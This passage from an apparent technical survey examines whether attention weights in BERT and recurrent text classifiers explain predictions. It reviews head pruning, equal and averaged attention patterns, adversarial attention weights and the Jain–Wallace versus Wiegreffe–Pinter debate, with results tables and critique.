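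Counting equations and unknowns suggests that other attention weights that give the same output also exist at BERT's size. Suppose all the keys in a 128-token input shift slightly. Each token's query has 64 numbers to adjust, and the head's output for that token depends on a weighted average of values that also have 64 numbers each, so new queries can usually restore all the outputs exactly. The keys contain 128 × 64 = 8,192 numbers, but 4,160 of the independent ways to change them have no effect on the weights once the queries adjust. That leaves 4,032 independent ways to change the whole matrix of weights without changing the output, half of the 128 × 63 = 8,064 that Brunner and colleagues' argument gives. If the keys have to stay fixed, the count leaves none. The count suggests, but does not prove, that the objection narrows the result without overturning it.

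Low rank is also less restrictive than it may seem. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (Likhosherstov, 2021) proves that, given the right input, a fixed attention module can approximate any sparse pattern, in which each token attends to only a few others and receives attention from only a few. The number of dimensions in the vectors needs to grow only with the logarithm of the text's length. But changing the input also changes the transformed vectors, so this result does not provide alternative attention weights with the same output.

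Larger heads would avoid the problem. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proposes making the head size equal to the input length, because smaller heads limit which attention patterns a model can express. With values that long, the transformed vectors of all the tokens could be independent. To make attention weights identifiable, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested a similar change, increasing the values from 64 numbers to 512. In their trained model, the vectors stayed independent up to about 380 tokens. With keys of 64 numbers, accuracy on film reviews rose from 80.3% to 87.7%, but the standard design reached 88.4% when they shrank its keys to a single number. These were one-layer models trained from scratch, and such small keys might not be enough for a model like BERT.

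## Replacing BERT's attention with fixed patterns

Some changes to a head's weights leave its output exactly the same. Researchers have also tested whether BERT still does its task after changes that do alter the output. If accuracy holds when a head's weights no longer depend on the text, the model can reach that accuracy without the particular weights shown on a heat map.

The invented head from the first section, which was updating [CLS] for the review "dull", shows what the main replacements do:

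| Change | Weights on [CLS], "dull", [SEP] | Head's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | (1.66, −0.22) |
| Remove the head | none | (0, 0) |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1.87, −0.07) |
| Average weights over many texts (invented) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | (1.36, 0.28) |
| Each token attends only to itself | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 2) |

Removing a head tests whether its output matters at all. The other changes keep the transformed vectors, which still depend on the words, and alter only how the head combines them.

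### Removing heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then set the output of one head at a time to zero. Accuracy changed little for most heads and rose for some. In a second test, they removed all but the best head from one layer at a time. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and no loss was statistically significant.

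These tests can make heads look less important than they are, because heads with similar functions can make up for one another. Michel and colleagues therefore also removed heads from the whole network cumulatively, starting with those that had the lowest importance score:

I_h = average over examples of |Att_h · ∂L/∂Att_h|

Here Att_h is the head's output and L is the loss. The score is the gradient estimate from the section on contributions, applied to a whole head instead of one token.

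Removing up to about 40% of the heads did not noticeably reduce accuracy on MNLI, but removing more reduced it sharply. The limit was about 60% on film reviews, and about 50% on paraphrases and on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. A heat map that averages all 144 heads therefore includes many whose weights are not needed for the task. Removing the remaining heads does lower accuracy, but it takes away both their weights and their transformed vectors, so the test does not show which of the two was needed.

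### Equal weights in fine-tuned BERT

Kovaleva and colleagues changed only the attention weights, giving each token in a text of L tokens a weight of 1/L. The head then adds the same vector, the average of all the transformed vectors, to every token. This vector still carries information about the words, but the head no longer selects among them.

Equal weights also stop a head from using [SEP] as a no-op. The earlier two-token head gave 0.9 of its attention to [SEP], and equal weights raise its output from 0.218 to 1.01. The test therefore greatly changes heads that normally add almost nothing.

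On each of the seven GLUE tasks, disabling certain heads improved the fine-tuned model's score. The largest gain from disabling one head ranged from 0.1 percentage points on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, to 1.2 on MRPC, a paraphrase task. On MRPC and RTE, a small task about whether one text implies another, disabling a random head raised the score on average. Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points. Disabling other heads lowered scores, and disabling whole layers lowered them by up to 0.2 points on MNLI and on QNLI, a question-answering task.

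The gains are weak evidence that learned attention does harm. RTE's validation set has only 277 examples, so the 3.2-point gain from the best of 12 layers is only nine more correct answers. With 144 heads, giving some of them equal weights would probably raise the score by chance. The small losses are more informative. BERT never trained with equal weights, so a large loss might have come from putting the model into an unfamiliar state, but a small loss is hard to explain that way.

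Disabling either of the two heads that link words such as "agitated" to the participants in the situation did not reduce accuracy. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this information. But they disabled the two heads separately, so each could have compensated for the other.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found heads whose learned weights mattered. The STS-B and RTE models both relied on heads 2-12 and 4-1, which gave large weights to words that appeared in both sentences. Comparing two sentences word by word is a sensible way to do either task, and a head with equal weights cannot do it. For these two heads, the attention map was a useful clue to what the model was doing. They could not find a similar interpretation for the heads that mattered on other tasks.

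### Equal weights in pre-trained BERT

In *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing*, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) used vectors from pre-trained BERT-base to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They then equalised the attention weights in one layer at a time. Equal weights in any of the first six layers improved that layer's predictions for contexts of up to 25 words. In deeper layers other than the last, equal weights made the predictions worse.

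They then tested BERT's grammar on 13 types of sentence. In "the game that the guard hates [MASK] bad", for example, the model should give "is" a higher score than "are". They report that the altered models did significantly better than the original on 8 of the 13 types and about equally well on 4 others. But this count takes the best altered layer for each type. No single altered model did that well, as their full results show:

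| Layer with equal weights | Types better than original | Same | Worse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | | | | 88.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 88.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 88.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 85.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 85.0% |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 88.8% |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 86.2% |

The averages give each sentence type the same importance, and the counts ignore statistical significance. Equal attention weights made little difference overall in layers 1, 2 and 6 but hurt performance in layers 4, 5 and 11. One sentence type required the model to choose a word like "himself" or "themselves" when a relative clause separated it from the noun it referred to. Altering layer 5 lowered accuracy on this type from 80% to 66%.

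Toneva and Wehbe also replaced the layer's value matrix with the identity matrix, so each head passed on a section of the incoming vectors without transforming it. The losses may therefore come from the changed values rather than the equal weights. The model still did about as well overall when layer 1, 2 or 6 lost both its learned weights and its learned values.

### Replacing every head with its average pattern

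Equal weights discard everything a head has learned about where to attend, including habits that are the same in every text, such as attending to the previous token. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, designed a test called PAPA that keeps these habits and removes only the part that varies with the text. It works as follows:

1. *Line up the inputs.* Researchers put the final [SEP] in the last position of every input, after any padding. If there are two sentences, the first [SEP] always goes in the middle.
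2. *Average the weights.* They run the model on the task's training texts without using the labels. For each head, they average the weight that position i gives to position j, ignoring padding.
3. *Substitute the averages.* The head now uses this fixed table of weights for every text. Only the padding differs, and each row is rescaled to sum to 1.
4. *Train a probe.* They freeze the model and train a small classifier on the vectors from all its layers.
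5. *Compare.* They train the same kind of probe on the unaltered model and compare the scores.

Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the verb, which is in position 3 in half the texts and position 4 in the other half. If its other weights on these two positions are negligible, the fixed table gives 0.4 to each position. The head's attention no longer depends on where the verb is in a given text, but 0.8 of it still goes to the two positions where the verb occurs. A head that always gives 0.8 to the final [SEP] keeps that weight, so PAPA largely preserves no-ops.

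Hassid and colleagues applied PAPA to BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a newer model of the same type, each in two sizes. They tested the models on six tasks, including judging grammar, classifying film reviews and finding names. Replacing every head lowered scores by 8% on average relative to the unaltered models. Replacing half the heads caused little or no loss in almost all cases, and BERT-base improved on some measures.

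To choose which half to replace, they mixed each head's normal weights A with its fixed weights C:

B = λA + (1 − λ)C

They trained λ together with the probe and replaced heads starting with those with the smallest λ. On MNLI, replacing heads in this order reduced accuracy less than replacing them at random or layer by layer. The result for half the heads therefore depends on choosing the heads well.

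Models that originally scored higher lost a larger share of their score when all heads were replaced. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better models make more use of attention that depends on the text. That is plausible, but the comparison covers only six models from three families, which also differ in training and design.

### What the controls show

An average loss of 8% suggests that the models keep 92% of their ability, but that depends on how well a model can do without moving any information between tokens. Hassid and colleagues measured this on RoBERTa-base with identity matrices, which make each token attend only to itself:

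| Task | Original | Average patterns | Identity | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar judgements (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 63% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Implication (MNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 40% |
| Named entities | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

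The last column shows how much of the score gap between the identity matrices and the original model the average patterns recover. On paraphrases, the average patterns lose only 4% of the original score, but the whole gap is just 0.05, and they recover less than half of it. On CoLA, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, they lose a third of the score, which contradicts Hassid and colleagues' statement that no relative drop exceeded 20%.

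Without mixing information between tokens, the score for finding names falls from 0.92 to 0.55, but fixed weights restore nearly all of the loss. Whether "Jordan" is a person or a country often depends on the neighbouring words, and a head can gather information from those words with the same weights in every text. Even a simple pattern not derived from data, in which attention declines with distance, reaches 0.77. On CoLA the same pattern reaches only 0.08, so grammar judgements need the positions that the heads learned to attend to and, to some extent, weights that fit the particular sentence.

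The identity matrices might do badly only because they put the model into an unusual state. Setting the heads' outputs to zero gave similar scores, 0.09 on CoLA and 0.57 on named entities, which makes this explanation less likely, although zero outputs are also unusual for the model. The film-review scores also overstate what the model can do without mixing information between tokens, because the probe itself takes a learned average over them.

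The probe also limits the conclusion, because it trains after the substitution and can learn to use whatever information survives. PAPA shows how much task information the altered model still contains, not whether an existing classifier's labels depend on its attention weights. Hassid and colleagues deliberately kept the models frozen and acknowledge that attention may work differently after fine-tuning.

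Pre-trained models lost more performance on their original task of predicting hidden words. The logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 when all heads used average patterns. If this is the natural logarithm, perplexity became about three to four and a half times as high. For ELECTRA, a similar model trained to spot replaced words instead, the rise was only 0.44. Hassid and colleagues infer that the other models are so specialised in predicting hidden words that they cannot adapt to the change. But ELECTRA was already much worse at this task and had less performance to lose, so the task may also need more text-specific attention than classification does.

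### Training after the replacement

*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (Li, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed patterns in a left-to-right model with 124 million parameters, applying them to the 25% of heads whose weights varied least between texts. Final perplexity rose by about 0.7% when the heads were fixed between 25% and 60% of the way through training, but by 8.2% when they were fixed after training had ended. The smaller rise shows that a model can adapt to fixed weights if training continues, but it doesn't show that a finished model doesn't depend on the weights it has learned.

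Heads with steady weights may still be important. Perplexity was 22.56 with ordinary attention, 22.92 when Li and colleagues fixed the weights of such heads, and slightly higher, at 23.02, when they removed the heads instead. They also fixed 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, a larger, already trained model, without retraining it. Accuracy on five tasks fell by only 0.37 points on average, but the losses grew as they fixed more heads.

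Models can also come to need text-specific weights during training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averaged attention by vocabulary token instead of position, measuring for example how much "October" usually attends to "was". Early in the training of three left-to-right Pythia models, replacing every head with these averages did not affect how well the models predicted text. The replacement began to hurt prediction around the time the models learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. This fits the finding that better BERT-like models lose more under PAPA, though the models and the averages are different.

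### Shifting attention in left-to-right models

If attention weights determined importance, moving attention towards a group of tokens should change what the model does with them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on four left-to-right models by adding a constant of at most 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, the average weight on these tokens rose by 16% to 24% in relative terms, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131.

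| Model | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | No significant effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Possible harm, from only two runs |
| OPT-1.3B | Better at short distances, worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not because of how much attention they receive. The experiment provides only limited support for this. They confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, but many of the tests used distances of 40 to 90. The increase, about 20%, is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus, so for the increase to be that small, these tokens must already have held about 80% of the attention. The average may therefore include other tokens.

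It is also unclear how far the results measure the model's behaviour. Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", which they define as the decline of attention with distance, not a decline in prediction quality.

Their separate test of name recall from a text does measure behaviour. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three others in 84% of trials, compared with 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT's attention declines less with distance, so its better recall is what one would expect, although they describe it as the opposite of what attention would predict. However, both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. This could be because the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

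### Steady accuracy and changed predictions

Most of these experiments report accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. If an altered model gets five examples wrong that the original got right, and five others right that the original got wrong, its accuracy is unchanged. Someone explaining the label of a particular text needs to know whether that label changed.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Preserved Accuracy*, measured both for BERT-base on MNLI after removing 45% of its heads:

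| Model | Accuracy | Same label as the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.5% | 100% |
| Heads removed | 80.9% | 87.8% |
| Heads removed, then fine-tuned again | 83.2% | 89.1% |
| Heads removed, then trained to imitate the original | 84.2% | 93.3% |

After the second fine-tuning, accuracy was only 1.3 points below the original model's, but 10.9% of the labels had changed. Out of 1,000 answers, for instance, 61 could have become wrong and 48 could have become right. Some examples may also have moved from one wrong label to another, since MNLI has three labels. The model trained to imitate the original was only 0.3 points less accurate than it, but still gave a different label for about one example in fifteen.

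Some of these changes may come from the extra training, because fine-tuning the same model twice can produce different labels. Extra training cannot explain the result before retraining, when 12.2% of the labels differed but accuracy had fallen by only 3.6 points. Xu and colleagues removed heads instead of fixing their weights, so their figures do not measure how many labels changed in the experiments with equal or average weights.

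The original and altered models can also give the same label because of different words. If a review calls a film "dull and badly acted", the original model might label it negative mainly because of "dull", and the altered model mainly because of "badly". Both labels are correct, so comparing accuracy or labels would not reveal the difference, but leave-one-out tests on both models could.

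## Altering attention in trained text classifiers, and the objections

Much of the dispute over attention as explanation comes from experiments on models simpler than BERT. In 2019, several researchers changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recorded the effect on the predictions. The classifiers were recurrent networks and similar models with one or two attention layers. People often cite the results as evidence about BERT, but some of the results depend on features of recurrent networks that BERT lacks.

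### Classifiers with one attention layer

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. Most of these experiments used a bidirectional version, which reads the text from both ends and produces a vector for each word, called a *hidden state*. The hidden state at "waste" depends on "waste" and on the words around it. An attention layer then gives each hidden state hₜ a weight αₜ. The weights sum to 1, and the classifier computes its label from the weighted sum

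c = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

The model has only one row of weights per text, so drawing a heat map doesn't require choosing a layer, a head or an updated token. It also has no residual connection, so everything the classifier uses from the text passes through c. If attention weights measured importance in any model, you would expect them to do so in one like this.

With two labels, the calculation is simpler still. The output layer reduces each hidden state to a single score sₜ, and the predicted probability of the positive label is

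p = σ(Σₜ αₜ sₜ)

where σ is the sigmoid function. The weights affect the prediction only through the average of these scores.

### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on film reviews, news articles, tweets, hospital records, question-answering data and sentence pairs.

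For the first test, they compared the weights with two other rankings of the words. One ranked words by the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed, and the other used leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of words in two rankings. It is 1 if all pairs are in the same order and 0 if only half are.

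| Task | Recurrent: attention and gradients | Recurrent: attention and leave-one-out | Averaging encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Records of patients with diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The averaging encoder processes each word separately. On film reviews, its attention and gradients put about 83% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 69% for the recurrent model. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent network causes the lower agreement, because its attention weights apply to hidden states that every word in the text can influence, while the heat map shows them on single words.

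Jain and Wallace concede that noise could lower the correlations, because many words hardly matter and their ranking is close to arbitrary. But such noise should also affect the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out, except on sentence pairs.

Other researchers reject this kind of test altogether. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues against judging one explanation method by its agreement with another, since the second may be wrong too. Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients and leave-one-out are not "ground truth".

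### Shuffling and searching for other weights

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was small even when one word had originally received most of the attention.

They also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the originals, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The divergence is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For example, it is 0.40 if a group of words with 58% of the attention loses all of it to words that had none, and the other weights stay the same.

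Jain and Wallace's main example is the hostile "waste of time" review from the first section, which the classifier gave a 0.01 probability of being positive. The search found weights concentrated on "was" instead of "waste" that gave the same 0.01, and shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either set of weights is misleading. Across the datasets, they often found alternative weights whose divergence from the original ones was close to the maximum.

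The one clear exception was hospital records that led the classifier to predict diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a great deal, and the search found only weights fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that reliably indicate diabetes, so that the prediction drops when those words lose their weight. Records without diabetes contain no such words, and the search succeeded easily on them.

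The tolerance of 0.01 is more lenient for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6 before the sigmoid, and any score below −3.9 passes the test because it gives an output under 0.02. At an output of 0.5, the score can move by only 0.04 in either direction. In the "waste" example, the label and the stated probability stayed the same, but the underlying score may have changed noticeably.

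The search had many alternative weights to choose from because, with two labels, new weights only have to sum to 1 and keep the average score the same. In a text of 179 words, the average for IMDB, the weights can move in 177 independent directions without changing the output. For 66 tokens, such a classifier has 64 free directions, while a BERT-base head is guaranteed only one.

### Why recurrent classifiers tolerate other weights

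Free directions explain why a search can find alternative attention weights, but not why randomly shuffling the weights often has so little effect. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) attribute this to the hidden states being very similar to one another. An average of identical vectors is the same whatever the weights, so when the vectors are very similar, shuffling the weights changes the average only slightly.

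They measured the similarity as *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all hidden states in the text. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On IMDB it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the words "was", "a" and "waste" have the scores below, and the attention moves from "waste" to "was":

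| Encoder | Scores of "was", "a", "waste" | Output with weights 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 | Output with weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | −4.6, −4.4, −4.8 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Each word separate | 0, 0, −5 | 0.011 | 0.44 |

In the recurrent model, the hidden state at "was" already contains the negative sentiment from "waste", so attending to either position gives the same result. In the other model, only the position of "waste" contains that sentiment.

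Mohankumar and colleagues then trained a recurrent classifier with a penalty for similar hidden states. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the weights now changed the predictions, and the weights agreed better with gradients. The ordinary classifiers had also attended heavily to punctuation, as BERT does. On Yelp reviews, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. In the retrained models it received very little.

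*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports a similar result from training that keeps each hidden state close to its own word. In one setting, on short film reviews, shuffling the attention weights lowered an ordinary classifier's score by 5.0 points and the retrained classifier's by 18.0. Alternative attention weights were also harder to find in a model whose extra training included predicting masked words.

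Similar hidden states cannot be the whole explanation, though. Mohankumar and colleagues' diabetes classifier had a conicity of 0.61, close to the figure for film reviews, yet attention mattered when Jain and Wallace classified patients with diabetes. Conicity is an average, so in a long hospital record it can hide a few words whose vectors stand out.

### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify the hidden states that matter to the layers after attention. This is easier than identifying the important words in the input, which they did not test.

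They set one weight αᵢ to zero and divided the others by 1 − αᵢ so that they again summed to 1. Without this rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. The calculation changes the sum by

αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (c − hᵢ)

so the effect depends on the weight and on how far the erased vector is from the average. Erasing a weight of 0.4 moves the sum by two thirds of that distance, and by nothing if the vector equals the average.

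The models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some had a single attention layer over all the words. Others, called hierarchical attention networks, had one layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. Serrano and Smith altered only the last attention layer, so in the hierarchical models they erased whole sentences.

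Erasing the item with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random item. When it did not, the two items' weights tended to be close. Attention weights therefore contained some information about importance. But in many cases the two erasures had nearly the same effect, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

Most predicted labels also stayed the same. In the hierarchical recurrent models, erasing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the label for about 9% of Yahoo questions and 14% of IMDB reviews. Yahoo questions average only about six sentences, but Serrano and Smith suggest that several of these may each be enough to identify the topic, so losing one is harmless.

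They therefore went on to erase items in order of importance until the label changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four:

- *random* order
- *attention*, largest weight first
- *gradient*, starting with the items whose weight, if raised, would most increase the model's confidence in its label
- *gradient × attention*, which multiplies the two

Ranking by attention often required fewer removals than random order, but ranking by gradient usually required even fewer. In each of the 16 models whose encoder mixes neighbouring words, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the weight, as in the earlier estimate of a token's whole contribution, often improved the ranking slightly.

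The gradient has an advantage in this test because it has a sign. A sentence that counts against the predicted label may get a large attention weight, even though erasing it makes the model more confident. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, give an example: "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The largest weights fell on "great", "too" and "bad". All three words bear on the sentiment, but ranking them by weight does not show which support the label and which oppose it. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a definition of importance that includes evidence for any label.

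With a recurrent encoder and one attention layer, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large part of a text before the label changed. They needed far fewer removals with an encoder that combines each word only with two neighbours on either side, and fewer still without any encoder. In that last case, ranking the items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better. They conclude that recurrent encoders spread the evidence for a label over many hidden states, which agrees with Jain and Wallace's explanation of their low correlations.

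### Objection: the weights were detached from the model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept Jain and Wallace's correlation test but dispute what the altered weights prove. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights directly, separately for each text, and did not show that any trained model would produce them. They acknowledge that the attention layer might assign a low likelihood to these alternatives.

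Ju and colleagues make a stronger version of this objection, arguing that a model whose attention weights have been manipulated "cannot even be regarded as a trained model" (quoted in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022).

The objection has more force against the search than against the shuffling. Weights that never arose in training would be expected to disturb the output, and experiments by Vashishth and colleagues confirm that they do. They gave all words equal weight in a recurrent classifier, either only after training or from the start:

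| Weights | Accuracy on film reviews (IMDB) | Accuracy on implication (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| Shuffled after training | 85.6% | 34.7% |
| Equal, imposed after training | 84.4% | 32.8% |
| Equal from the start of training | 89.9% | 33.9% |

On film reviews, equal attention weights lowered performance by 6.3 points when the model had not trained with them and by 0.8 when it had. Most of the loss therefore came from the mismatch between training and testing. If anything, changing the weights without retraining the model makes attention look more important than it is, so it is a poor explanation for why shuffling the weights barely changes an output. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the search, which looks specifically for combinations of weights that leave the output unchanged and discards the rest.

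### Objection: an explanation need not be the only one

Jain and Wallace treat a second heat map that gives the same result as a reason to distrust the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation. If a review contains several damning passages, each sufficient for a negative label, attention to one of them is a reasonable explanation even if attention to another would have given the same result. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this argument. They would prefer a model to highlight all the evidence, but accept that some people may be satisfied with a sufficient part of it.

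The reply works for two informative words, such as "dull" and "boring", but less well for "waste" and "was", because "was" gives no reason to call a review negative. The alternative weights succeed only because the hidden state at "was" contains information from other words. A heat map that highlights "was" could therefore correctly show which vector the model used but mislead a reader about which word mattered.

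Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that some definitions of explanation require only plausibility, and a second plausible explanation does not make the first less plausible. But they grant that multiple sets of weights are a problem if explanation means knowing which inputs the output depends on.

Naim and Asher try to remove the problem by showing that the original and adversarial weights have nearly the same efficient attention, a result they report for the recurrent set-up of Wiegreffe and Pinter. Their own theory gives little reason to expect this, because adversarial weights only have to match the prediction, not the attention layer's output. The short film reviews in their test also average 19 words, while Jain and Wallace's hidden states have at least 128 numbers. When a text has fewer words than the hidden state has numbers, computing efficient attention normally removes nothing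 from the weights, so two very different sets of weights should remain different.

### Objection: some tasks do not need attention

If a classifier does just as well without learned attention, shuffling its attention weights should have little effect, and the result reveals nothing about attention in models that depend on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested for this by training classifiers with all attention weights fixed at equal values. They measured F1, which combines the share of positive cases the model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both news tasks from their later experiments, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". F1 fell further on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. That task was also the exception in Jain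 and Wallace's results.

This is a fair criticism of the choice of tests, but it also weakens the case for attention heat maps. People use them to display attention in classifiers like these, including film-review classifiers, where equal weights lowered F1 only from 0.902 to 0.879. In such cases the map shows a component that the model mostly did not need.

Vashishth and colleagues go further and argue that attention over a single text is just a gate that scales each hidden state up or down, and so is not really attention. In tasks with two texts, the weights also depend on the second text. In their experiments, altering attention did much more damage on these tasks, as the SNLI column above shows. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in two-text tasks.

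The design of their model explains the drop in accuracy more simply. To decide whether one sentence implies another, their recurrent model computed its label from a weighted sum over the first sentence only, and the second sentence affected only the weights. Making the weights equal therefore hid the second sentence from the classifier, and accuracy fell to about a third, the level of guessing among three labels. The weights mattered, but the experiment does not show that the words with the largest weights mattered most. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train models with different attention but the same predictions failed on question answering and implication tasks. The same design may be responsible, if the question could affect the prediction only through the weights.

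### Objection: attention varies between training runs anyway

Adversarial attention weights that differ greatly from the originals mean little if ordinary training produces differences just as large. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' attention weights were similar on short film reviews but varied widely on hospital records of patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less remarkable.

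This gives a useful baseline for how much the weights vary, but it does not show whether they are faithful. Two models with different starting values may depend on different words, so each heat map could accurately reflect its own model.

### A model trained to attend elsewhere

To meet their own objection about detached weights, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, the training loss was

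TVD(new prediction, original prediction) − λ KL(new weights ‖ original weights)

TVD is the change in probability, and KL measures how far the new weights are from the old ones. A larger λ pushes the model harder to attend elsewhere. One set of parameters now had to work for every text.

| Task | Ordinary attention, F1 | Equal weights, F1 | Moderately different attention: F1 (divergence) | Strong pressure to differ: F1 (divergence) |
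|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.643 (0.69) |
| Anemia: chronic or acute? | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.821 (0.62) |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.885 (0.69) |

Models with moderately different attention did about as well as the originals on all four tasks. On long film reviews, the predictions of a model trained to imitate the original while attending to different words differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, compared with 0.011 when the imitation wasn't trained to attend differently. Nearly all the attention could move to other words with F1 falling by less than two points. On the medical tasks, moving it that far made the models perform worse than giving every word equal weight did.

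Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easily the weights can change, but confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks. They say this finding "should provide pause" to anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from attention. The results for film reviews support Jain and Wallace more than Wiegreffe and Pinter's title suggests.

A drawback of training a new model is that its parameters differ from the original's, so it may really depend on the words it attends to. Jain and Wallace artificially altered the original model's attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to obtain weights that arose naturally. Neither procedure directly measures whether the original model depended on the words highlighted in its heat map.

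### Using the weights to guide a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the attention weights identify useful words. They trained a simple network that processes each word without its context and forced it to combine the words using weights it had not learned itself. The adversarial weights came from models trained with λ = 0.001.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
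|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the original weights than with the ones it learned for itself. Attention in the recurrent models had therefore picked out words that are informative on their own, which arbitrary weights would not do. On film reviews, the network performed much worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights.

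Anemia is the exception, with scores of 0.931 for the original weights and 0.932 for the adversarial ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the large share of positive records in this dataset and to a few predictive words that an adversary cannot easily avoid. The adversarial weights also diverged less from the originals on this task, by about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 on the others.

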